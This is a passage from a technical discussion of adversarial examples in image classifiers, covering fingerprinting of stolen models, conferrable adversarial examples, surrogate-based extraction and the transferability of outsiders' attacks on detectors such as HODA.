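Even a copy matches only half the time at a margin of 0.01, and almost any network matches at a margin of 10. The exact figures depend on the assumed standard deviations, but the difference in match rates between copies and other networks is always small at both extremes.

Cao and colleagues tested their fingerprints, each made of 100 inputs, on classifiers including 15 modified copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier and 80 unrelated ones. Fingerprints made with IPGuard and Carlini-Wagner distinguished the modified copies from the unrelated classifiers about equally well. Those made with FGSM and its iterative version did worse, because either the modified copies labeled the inputs differently from the original or the unrelated classifiers gave them the same labels as the original.

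They also describe FGSM examples as lying far from the decision boundary. If those examples also have a large margin, shallowness cannot explain why FGSM examples settle late in the hardness experiment. But a long step does not guarantee a large margin, and their FGSM examples were targeted, while those of Sadeghzadeh and colleagues were not.

A surrogate, meaning a new network trained on the original's answers, is harder to identify than a modified copy because it shares none of the original's parameters. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) found in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* that IPGuard distinguished surrogates from independently trained CIFAR-10 networks with an AUC of only 0.63, compared with 1.0 for their own fingerprints.

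Their method looks for adversarial examples that transfer to surrogates of the original but not to independent networks, a property they call conferrability. For a given wrong label, the score is

(share of surrogates fooled) × (1 − share of independent networks fooled)

An example that fools 95 percent of surrogates scores 0.095 if it also fools 90 percent of independent networks, and 0.95 if it fools none of them. Lukas and colleagues accepted only examples that scored at least 0.95. To find these, they trained 18 surrogates and 18 independent networks and optimised each perturbation against both groups at once.

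A large margin on the original model makes an adversarial example more likely to fool both surrogates and independent networks, so margin alone cannot separate the two. Conferrable examples, which fool surrogates but not independent networks, must exploit something that only the surrogates learned from the original. Surrogates train on the original's labels, including its mistakes, whereas independent networks train on the true labels. Conferrable examples exploit the weaknesses that surrogates acquire through the original's labels.

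When Lukas and colleagues raised the limit on perturbation size from 0.01 to 0.1, the share of matching labels they required before calling a network a copy rose from 63 to 87 percent. This is probably because larger perturbations also fooled more independent networks, which is consistent with the transfer results for FGSM and PGD.

A determined thief can still remove these fingerprints. They failed against surrogates adversarially trained from scratch, and against a network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 images with the original model's labels. Some owners may prefer a watermark, a set of unusual responses built into the network during training. Chakraborty and colleagues include such responses in their 2025 defence. However, a watermark can reduce accuracy, and adding one to an existing classifier requires further training, whereas a fingerprint requires no change to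 the network.

### Adversarial examples made by outsiders

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues made the examples for all four difficulty profiles with full access to the target model. An owner who tests or fingerprints a classifier has the same access. An outsider usually has to make adversarial examples on a surrogate model and hope they transfer, so the four profiles may not describe an outsider's queries.

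Many of these queries will not fool the target. Juuti and colleagues used JBDA to copy a classifier of handwritten digits with 102,400 queries, then made untargeted adversarial examples on the surrogate with a perturbation limit of 64/255. FGSM's examples fooled the target 24.4 percent of the time, those of an iterative version 57.4 percent, and random noise 7.5 percent. The two attacks' perturbations had almost the same average L2 norm, 9.2 and 9.3, so size does not explain why the iterative version's examples transferred more than twice as often.

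When an adversarial example fails to transfer, the target model usually classifies the distorted photograph correctly. The example's hardness degree then measures how late the model's prediction settled on the correct label, which is largely unrelated to the stability of a wrong label.

Depth may not transfer to the target either. Suppose the surrogate's margins typically differ from the target's by 3. A Carlini-Wagner example with a margin of 0.01 on the surrogate could be well short of the target's boundary or well past it. About half of these examples would fail, and the rest would be deeper on the target than on the surrogate, so they might settle earlier than white-box examples do. A PGD example with a margin of 10 on the surrogate would probably still fool the target, though its margin there could be smaller.

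JBDA offers a partial check, because its queries come from FGSM steps on a surrogate and Sadeghzadeh and colleagues measured their hardness degrees on the target. Most were medium or high, which resembles the white-box FGSM profile. But a JBDA image can accumulate several steps of 0.1, and the surrogate was a poor copy of the target, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. No similar check exists for Carlini-Wagner, PGD or AutoAttack. HODA's detection rates for adversarial sequences also come from white-box examples, so they may be too high or too low for attackers without white-box access.

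An outsider who can see the target's scores does not need a surrogate, because Square, the last attack in AutoAttack, can run directly on the target. Its successful examples there should be shallow. But Square may need thousands of queries for one image, and the target still labels nearly all of them correctly. A detector such as HODA would therefore receive mostly failed attempts, whose difficulty profile could be quite different from that of the successful examples.
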